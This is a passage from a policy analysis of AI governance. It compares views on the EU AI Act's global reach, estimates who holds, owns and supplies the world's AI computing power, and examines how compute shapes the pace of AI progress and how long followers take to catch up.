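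The two analyses differ on chatbots. Brookings expected most websites to tell all their visitors that they were talking to a machine, because adding the notice is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because showing it only to Europeans is also trivial. Since both options take almost no effort, the outcome depends on whether customers outside Europe come to see the notice as a sign of honesty.

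Both analyses concern the 2021 draft, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The final Act has them, and scholars disagree about whether developers can offer different versions of these models in different markets. Almada and Radu think this would often cost too much. Only a few companies can afford to train the models, and smaller firms build products on them, so a rule that changes a model affects everything built on it. Crum thinks AI is easy to vary by market because suppliers can tailor applications to each country.

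Almada and Radu mainly describe models, and Crum describes applications, so both could be right. Even for models, the high cost of training prevents developers from making a separate version for Europe only if the rule affects training from the start. If a developer can satisfy a rule in post-training, which took only a small fraction of EngGPT2's computing time, it can train one model and adapt it cheaply for Europe.

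Almada and Radu mainly object that the Act may spread without the values it is meant to protect. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power over the single market and used the methods of product safety law, which treat risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This approach works reasonably well for a faulty machine but badly for harms to rights that are hard to quantify or that build up from many small intrusions. Providers and private standards bodies also have to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones, so they decide much of what it means in practice. Countries that copy the Act may take on these weaknesses too.

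The concern extends to treaties. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, was negotiating an AI convention based on broader principles. In 2022 the EU authorised the Commission to join the talks and push for consistency with the AI Act. Almada and Radu argue that this put spreading the EU's law ahead of the rights it was supposed to serve. Their argument shows only that the EU can have more power over a rule's wording than over its results, not that it lacks power.

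Crum doubts that the EU will be the main author of global rules, and offers "experimentalist governance" as an alternative. In this theory, developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. They share broad goals, try different rules, watch one another's results and borrow what works. Crum argues that the AI Act fits this pattern because it leaves so much open. It sets procedures more often than fixed requirements, and it combines two systems of supervision, with national authorities overseeing most high-risk applications and an office in Brussels overseeing general-purpose models. Other countries would find this hard to copy in full.

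Experimentalism is a plausible account of how governments learn, but it explains less about how they make a powerful company obey. A government can borrow a good rule from abroad and still lack the means to enforce it. Crum's argument therefore does more to weaken the claim that the EU alone will set the world's rules than the claim that states can regulate without owning the computing infrastructure.

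### When customers cannot do without the supplier

The infrastructure view and the law-and-norms view are usually compatible. A supplier that controls the computers may still obey EU rules because it wants to sell in the EU. The two views conflict when the supplier, or the government with authority over it, would rather withdraw the service than accept the rule. The result then depends on whether customers can do without that supplier.

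Suppose the job-ranking company threatens to leave the EU unless the EU relaxes the rule. If a competitor can take over its customers, the company gives up its European profit and the rule stays in place. If nobody else sells anything comparable, employers lose a tool they rely on, and the EU comes under pressure to relax the rule.

Bradford's condition about inelastic targets covers only whether customers can leave the market, but the regulator's bargaining position also depends on whether those customers can replace the supplier. Siegmann and Anderljung expected substitutes for AI, including human labour, to become harder to find as AI improves and businesses build it into their work. They argue that this makes a Brussels effect more likely, because customers who need AI will keep buying it when compliance raises the price. The same dependence also strengthens a supplier's threat to withdraw.

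If users can swap one model for another, as Crum claims, the regulator benefits because no single company can cut off a whole market. But the replacement also needs computing power. If every adequate model runs on chips or clouds that one foreign government can withhold, that government can block the alternatives too. The threat to cut off access is much weaker if customers can run a good enough open-weight model on machines already in the regulator's territory.

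## Who controls the world's AI computing power

Whether a foreign government could cut a whole market off from AI depends on where the chips are, who owns them and who can make more. No public register records this. *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital technology, gives several reasons: companies treat their capacity as a trade secret, governments treat it as a security matter, and there is no agreed standard for reporting it. Researchers therefore rely on customs records, company accounts and cloud providers' websites. These sources measure different things, so a country's share of the world's AI compute can be large on one measure and small on another.

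### Where the chips are

An estimated 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States. This estimate comes mainly from customs records, which show where shipments of chips and servers ended up. China makes some of its own chips, which these records don't cover, so Epoch AI added Chinese production to imports and estimated China's share at about 10%.

Both figures are totals for the whole period, and the American share has risen since 2024. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reports Epoch AI's yearly data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips, nearly twice its share of the computing power, because the chips it could buy or make were weaker.

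Customs records have gaps, and two countries can record the same trade differently. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this discrepancy consistent with smuggling. Estimates of China's share of AI computing power can therefore depend on which country's records the researcher trusts.

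*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older and much-quoted estimate, used a different method. It added up the performance of known AI supercomputers and found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China. These are shares of the systems in the data set, not of all the world's AI computing power. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's supercomputer data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. The two methods give similar results for the United States, but Epoch AI contributed to both estimates. Because most global figures in this field come from Epoch AI, agreement between published figures is weaker confirmation than it looks.

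Counting data centres is a much less useful way to compare countries' AI computing power, because a small server hall counts the same as a site with a hundred thousand accelerators. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, but Germany's higher count does not show that it has more AI compute than China.

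### Who owns them

A chip in Finland may belong to a company in Seattle, so ownership has to be estimated separately from location. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers, including Oracle, increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with the equivalent of about five million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. Google leads because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, which account for almost four million of those five million, while the other hyperscalers have relied mostly on Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

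No hyperscaler publishes an inventory of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from revenue data. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much comes from each. They attributed about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Meta. Data centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers buy only these products from Nvidia. Meta's share of data centre sales was therefore 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%.

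Epoch AI then checked this against Meta's capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of that spending than in 2024. That seemed unlikely, since AI was presumably driving the growth in spending, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Such adjustments are judgements, and the figure for any one company could be wrong by a few percentage points. The combined figure for the hyperscalers is more reliable because Nvidia's own disclosures constrain it.

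Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also uses "owner" loosely, attributing some data centres to a technology company even though a developer or outside investors own part of them. The figures are therefore unsuitable for valuing a company's assets, but reasonable for studying control, since a passive investor is unlikely to decide who may use the machines.

The figures also go out of date quickly, which is a harder problem. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued through 2026, more than half of the compute that existed at the end of the year was added after the period covered by the ownership estimates. Google may have extended its lead, because its TPU supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs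 to outside customers such as Anthropic, so researchers can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU.

### Who uses them

The companies that build frontier models use much less compute than the hyperscalers own. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where it mainly came from |
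|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of a world total of about 20 million.

The best evidence for these estimates is electricity use. OpenAI has disclosed that its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from power use, based on how much computation each chip generation does per watt. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold while its electricity use grew between nine- and tenfold. The estimate for Google DeepMind is much less certain because Google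 does not disclose what share of its chips the lab uses.

OpenAI was probably the world's largest user of AI computing power, although it rented that power rather than owning it. Anthropic rented much of its computing power from Google, whose AI laboratory competes with it. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. A developer can therefore have more computing power than its rivals and still depend on one of them for continued access to it.

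This matters less to the US government, because all five developers and the companies they mainly rent from are American. The government has legal authority over both. The estimates leave out Chinese developers, so they don't measure the US share of all the compute used for frontier AI.

### Three tests of compute sovereignty

Location, ownership and supply can each give a different answer to the question of whose compute it is. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, propose three tests for a country that wants to know how sovereign it is:

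- Territory: how much AI compute is inside the country?
- Owner: what is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
- Chip vendor: what is the nationality of the companies whose chips are in them?

They do not treat any one test as correct. A government that fears losing access in a crisis may be content to have data centres within its borders, although it then has to find the land, water and electricity for them. One that fears foreign interference will care more about who owns them.

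To apply the tests, the researchers extended the 2023 census of cloud regions that divided the world into Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert. They added three European cloud companies (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud) to the original three American and three Chinese ones. The nine have about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips for running finished models. Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI compute from these providers, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

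Each test leaves fewer countries with a claim to sovereignty. All 33 countries have some AI compute on their territory, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have any in data centres run by domestic companies. According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford results, only the United States and China pass the vendor test, and American companies supply more than 95% of the accelerators. That percentage can't be a share of all the world's chips, because the researchers recorded which chips each region offered, not how many.

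Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Sweden and fills it with Nvidia chips. Its compute is Swedish by the territory test but American by the owner test and, because Nvidia is American, by the vendor test. If a Swedish firm bought the data centre, the compute would become Swedish by the owner test, but the firm would still have to buy replacement chips from Nvidia or another foreign supplier.

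The global data sets would show the same split for this data centre. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate would count the chips under Sweden, and its ownership estimate would count them under the American company. If OpenAI rented the machines, they would also be included in the compute OpenAI uses. Adding these figures together would count the same chips more than once. Richardson and colleagues found that such cases are common in their study of data centres outside the United States.

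A count of regions with AI chips understates the American lead in computing power. The census found 27 such regions in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on scenarios for European AI, estimates that all of Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed for the earlier census generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

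The census also misses anything that cloud companies don't advertise. The 2023 census found no H100s in China, but as TIME pointed out, this showed only that cloud companies did not advertise any there. Banned chips are more likely to be in private clusters, out of public view.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has adopted the method because it is cheap, transparent and easy to repeat, according to its paper *The geography of AI compute*. It now collects the data automatically for smaller geographical units called availability zones, and ranks each zone by its best chip. The top tier includes both the ageing A100 and the much newer B300, so a zone with a few A100s ranks the same as one with thousands of B300s. Governments can use these data to see whether they have any suitable compute, but not to compare themselves with the United States.

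### Who can make more

Owning today's chips matters less if someone else decides who gets the next generation. An AI chip starts as a design, usually from Nvidia. TSMC then prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using ASML's extreme ultraviolet light machines. Separate factories make the high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor very quickly. Finally, TSMC packages the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows.

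Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply the four leading American designers took at three of these stages.

| Stage | Main companies | Home | Share of world supply taken by the four US designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | (they are the designers) |
| Printing machines | ASML | Netherlands | no estimate |
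| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC | Taiwan | about 11% in 2024 and 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States | nearly all in late 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | about 80–85% after capacity grew in 2025 |

Estimates of Nvidia's share depend on what they count. The World Bank gives it 92% of the market for data centre GPUs in 2023, while Stanford HAI gives it a little over 60% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The second estimate also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which are not GPUs. Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software that most developers use to program its chips, because customers who switch to another company's chips may have to rewrite their code.

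The scarcest component has changed. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Memory then became the limit, and Epoch AI expected it to remain so through 2027. Memory's share of the cost of a chip's components grew from about half in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines for them. Wafers limited production less because AI chips used only a small part of the supply, so their designers could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. Outbidding them will become harder as AI chips take a larger share.

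When the wafers, memory or packaging needed for AI chips are scarce, making more chips for one customer leaves fewer for others. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made this argument against letting Nvidia make more H200 chips for China. The H200 shares at least one of these inputs with every leading American AI chip, so making more of it would probably mean fewer chips for American buyers. A country's share of the world's compute therefore depends partly on how a few manufacturers divide their output.

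The table also shows how much American power over AI chips depends on companies in other countries. The United States has the designers and one of the three memory makers, but it cannot produce a leading AI chip without Taiwan, and Taiwan cannot produce one without Dutch machines. American control over the supply chain works because allied governments and companies have cooperated. Samsung shipped about seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American export controls in effect closed that market. Under American pressure, the Dutch government bars ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

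This is good evidence that the US government can direct foreign suppliers, at least while those suppliers' governments agree. Farrell and Newman found that the same condition applies in finance. TSMC started production at an expanded American site in 2025, which reduces dependence on Taiwan but is far from ending it.

The United States and China are both vulnerable to semiconductor supply shocks, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed. Its researchers used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how a loss of chips would affect each economy. They modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the American and Chinese supply chains. Because the method covers chips in all kinds of products, the ratio measures economic harm, not how much AI each country could still build. It suggests that China has more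 to lose from a rupture, which strengthens America's bargaining position. But the United States could still be badly hurt, and American companies are the main buyers of Taiwan's AI chips.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that American debates concentrate on semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and frontier models, where the United States is strong. Rhodium Group's own analysis runs from raw materials, intermediate components and energy through to communications networks and the devices people use. The firm expects China to win a large part of several of these markets unless the United States and its partners respond. If Rhodium Group is right, the United States has strong chokepoints at some stages of the supply chain but could face Chinese ones at others, and a ranking based on chips alone would overstate American power.

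### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 18%. They differ mostly because researchers count different things.

| China's share | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, by operations; excludes smuggled chips and rented compute | Epoch AI |
| About 10% | Compute that ended up in China since 2022, including domestic production | Epoch AI |
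| About 11.5% | Chips owned by Chinese companies, by electrical power | Europe 2031 |
| About 12–14% | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus compute rented abroad, April 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| 15% | Performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| 18% | Number of chips received since 2022 | Banyan Hill |

Europe 2031 used Epoch AI's ownership data, so the difference between China's 5% share of computing capacity and its 11.5% share of power comes entirely from the unit. Chinese-made chips need more electricity for the same number of operations. If both shares are right, Chinese-owned chips draw about two and a half times as much power per operation as those elsewhere. The higher figure is the right one for planning electricity grids, and the lower one for comparing the capacity to train models.

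Counting operations can also understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with little arithmetic power, to comply with American export controls, but with very fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, or running models. China's share of the world's capacity to run models is therefore probably larger than its share of operations.

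Smuggled chips account for another part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates them at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's legal imports and domestic production came to roughly 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips gives about 1.9 million, which raises China's share of the world total from around 6% to around 9%. The total stays at 20 million because it already includes these chips as Nvidia sales.

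ChinaTalk also counted the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It described this as about an eighth of the world total, though 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh. A separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need, was nearly the same. This supports the figure, but ChinaTalk's 90% range is still wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk has also already revised its estimate of the share of China's compute that comes from rented machines abroad, from more than a third in April 2026 to about a fifth by November, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

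Some chips are missing from all of these counts. The world total in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers five designers. Huawei is the only Chinese one, so the total excludes any chips sold by smaller Chinese designers. Published totals also differ. Stanford HAI gives 17.1 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, while Epoch AI gives about 20 million. In Stanford HAI's series, capacity grows by three to four million in each of the second and third quarters of 2025 but by only half a million in the fourth, so the data for the last quarter were probably incomplete.

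An estimate of what Chinese developers can train today should include smuggled and rented chips, but an estimate of what China could keep running if every foreign supplier cut it off should exclude the rented ones, because their owners can end the service. The United States stays ahead whichever chips are counted. Even at the top of ChinaTalk's range, China would have less than a quarter of the world's AI compute, while five American companies own 71%.

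### What can be shown about control of data

Researchers can say with some confidence that most AI compute is in the United States, but nobody has produced a credible estimate of the share of the world's data that each country controls.

One difficulty in measuring who controls what share of the world's data is that control takes several forms, which cannot meaningfully be added together. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British Parliament, treats data as a layer of digital sovereignty separate from infrastructure, covering how people store, process, move and own data. A single medical record might belong to a hospital in Kenya, sit on a server in Ireland and be open to American legal demands under the CLOUD Act. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) discusses another form of control, a state's ability to regulate the flow of data across its borders. A country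 can have this legal power without owning any data centres.

The World Bank estimates that the United States hosts 50% of the world's secure internet servers, accounts for 87% of cloud computing exports, and has nearly 40% of the capacity of co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their own machines. These figures are indirect, but they make it very likely that American companies store or process a large part of other countries' data. They do not show how much data the servers hold, or whether the provider may read it or train a model on it.

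The 87% figure is probably the most relevant of the three to legal control, because it reflects how much other countries rely on providers subject to the CLOUD Act. But it covers only exports, so it cannot be read as a share of the world's data. For example, it excludes data that a Chinese company stores in China with a Chinese cloud provider.

Training data are even harder to measure because developers have become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the data sets for several of their largest models. Outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train a model, but they have no similar way to find out which data the developer used or who had the rights to them.

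The volume of training data is a poor measure of how useful it is, because a small, well-chosen collection can be better than a much larger one. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, but this text may not add much that is useful for training. Stanford HAI also reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several tests. It attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

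Individual deals are better documented. In May 2025 the New York Times agreed to let Amazon use its content for training, and Meta was reportedly holding similar talks with other news organisations. Developers are turning to such private collections as the supply of good public text runs low. AI companies cannot get this material simply by owning more chips, but those with the most computing power are also among the best able to pay for it.

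## How far computing power sets the pace of AI progress

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but that gives the United States control over the pace of AI only if progress depends on computing power and followers cannot make up for a lack of it. Good evidence suggests that progress at the frontier does depend on computing power. But a shortage holds followers back only for a while, because methods improve and spread.

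### How compute becomes progress

Developers need compute to run experiments, train models and serve customers, whose payments help buy more chips. Some compute now also runs AI agents that help with the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats shortages of compute for training, experiments and these agents as separate possible bottlenecks. A developer with enough chips for one huge training run may still progress slowly if it lacks the compute to test ideas for the next one.

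Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A year earlier, its revenue covered only half of its compute bill. The company spent $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion on serving paying customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of its models.

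Anthropic still made an operating loss, mainly because of research and development. Its five largest compute contracts will cost an estimated $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the hardware, more than twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026. The company also reports that demand exceeds its available compute, so a chip shortage limits both its experiments and the revenue that would fund later ones.

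### How much progress comes from more compute

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by the compute they save. A new method that reaches the same capability with a third of the operations is a threefold efficiency gain. "Algorithmic progress" measured this way often includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods. They related the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to each model's training compute, release date and developer. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period,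 while the compute behind the top-scoring models rose about 5,000-fold. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute than its rivals.

The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates growth at the true frontier. The best early model in the sample was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. A weak starting point makes both the growth in compute and the share of progress it explains look larger. The sample also ends before most of the recent progress in reasoning models.

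Methods matter far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. Skill also varies widely. After allowing for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a single company's models could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. A developer with few chips can therefore do well by training small models with unusual skill, but this evidence suggests that it will struggle to produce the world's best model.

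Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists one well-known estimate of threefold a year, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 64, and another with a median of sixteenfold. Its own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found four- to fivefold gains with calculations based on either of two generations of Meta's Llama models. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues measured is equivalent to three- to fourfold a year.

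The estimates vary so much because companies rarely disclose their training compute and because benchmarks stop being informative once most models do well on them. Few estimates fully cover post-training, which has driven much recent progress. Epoch AI also notes that models improved during a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

A small experiment supports the emphasis on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data improved efficiency twelvefold and better model designs only 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a five-thousandth of the number used to pre-train EngGPT2, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.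 They also argue that better designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, where earlier designs became unstable or ran out of memory. Efficiency figures don't measure this benefit, which helps only developers with enough compute for large runs.

### Whether better methods need large computers

A shortage of compute will not hold researchers back for long if they can find and use better methods on a few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors used. Half of the methods could have been developed with eight or fewer H100 chips. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight GPUs.

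Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the number of operations used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and on current trends a typical method would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028. The study also covers only the published experiments behind successful methods. It leaves out failed attempts and unpublished work at closed laboratories, both of which could require a lot of compute.

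In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked how much compute a developer needs to benefit from a method, rather than to invent it. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level that required larger training runs. Most of the other improvements they tested gave the same small gain at every training size.

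They then extended these curves to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes helped large developers more than small ones. For a developer using very little compute, total progress since 2012 may have been only about twentyfold. The extrapolation is the weakness of this result. Epoch AI points out that the experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the runs they are supposed to explain.

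These two studies are compatible. A small team can invent a method that only a large developer can fully exploit, as happened with the Transformer. Some good methods may even look useless in small tests, so only developers with large computers would discover them. Still, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that enough improvements work at low compute to keep language models progressing under even the strictest hardware controls. If so, a chip shortage would only slow progress.

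### How a lead erodes

The first developer to reach a new capability pays heavily for it, but the price of using that capability then falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of computing itself has fallen only about a sixth as fast.

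Followers can also get the capability without repeating the leader's work, by reading published methods, hiring people who know the unpublished ones or downloading open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, lets a follower benefit from the leader's compute without owning it. This shortcut takes especially little compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the original.

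Leading AI developers now publish less about how they build their models. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Developers cannot so easily stop rivals from learning from their models' outputs, which they have to show to customers, or from hiring their employees.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on widely adopting a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, than on being first to invent it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised production across many industries. It had trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. The theory suggests that a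 country with slightly older AI models could gain more than the leader if its firms and workers used them better.

Ding's argument about economic power is strong, but it bears only indirectly on the pace of AI progress, since it allows one country to lead at the frontier while another profits more. Computing power still matters under this argument because wide adoption of AI requires a great deal of inference, as RAND's comparison with factory equipment implied. Ding's cases also unfolded over decades, which gave followers time to train engineers. And AI systems already contribute to AI research, whereas electricity did not help to invent better electricity.

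### Efficiency also helps the leader

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why falling training costs need not close the gap between leading developers and the rest. When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), but every developer can also train a better model on its existing budget (the performance effect).

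Suppose a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual each spend a fixed amount on training, and none of them can yet build a model that writes reliable software. As efficiency improves, the large company can build one first, then the medium-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company can build a much better model on the same budget, and the three remain in the same order.

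Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, similarly argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

The example assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone gets the new methods at once. In practice, large developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, so their lead may grow. But a lead loses its value on tasks where performance has little room to improve. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better one adds little. Pilz and colleagues expect a small advantage to matter most where one side wins at another's expense, as in financial trading. A state worried about cyberattacks may therefore value a six-month lead much more than a company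 that wants a customer service chatbot would.

The leader's advantage could also grow if AI takes over AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that this could make a temporary lead durable. The effect depends largely on whether extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a lack of compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute, using data on how far four AI companies shifted from staff to compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means that either input can largely replace the other, while a value near 0 means that adding one is useless without adding the other.

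Whitfill and Wu's first model gave 2.58, which implies that good researchers can largely replace compute. Their second model accounted for the need to run larger experiments as frontier models grow, and gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under that model, a thousand brilliant automated researchers would mostly wait for chips. The data cannot settle which result is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which could badly distort the second result. Compute would probably help the leader in either case, since automated researchers need chips to run on.

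### How long a follower needs to catch up

A simple formula shows how these forces combine. Suppose the leader has just trained a new model, and a follower wants to match it. Three numbers matter:

- G is the leader's compute advantage. If G = 10, the leader used ten times as much training compute as the follower has.
- r is the yearly efficiency gain. If r = 3, the same capability needs a third as much compute a year later.
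- g is the yearly growth of the follower's compute. If g = 1.5, it grows by half each year.

After t years, the follower has gᵗ times as much compute as at the start, and each operation achieves rᵗ times as much. The follower catches up when these two factors together equal the leader's original advantage:

(r × g)ᵗ = G, and therefore t = ln G / ln(r × g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

If G = 10 and r = 3, a follower whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year needs ln 10 / ln 9.9, or about 1.0 year, and one whose compute grows only 1.5-fold a year needs ln 10 / ln 4.5, or about 1.5 years. A tenfold advantage is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which is slightly slower than 3.3-fold growth.

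The table shows the delay in years for a tenfold advantage.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Follower's compute grows 1.5-fold a year | Follower's compute grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the leader's advantage, a hundredfold advantage only doubles these delays. But the formula measures the time to match one particular model, and the leader keeps training new ones. If r = 3 and both sides' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the follower stays about a year behind indefinitely. If the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, the delay gets longer with each new model. With growth of 3.3-fold a year for the leader and 1.5-fold for the follower, the delay is 1.5 years for today's model, 2.1 for the model the leader trains next year and 2.6 for the one after that.

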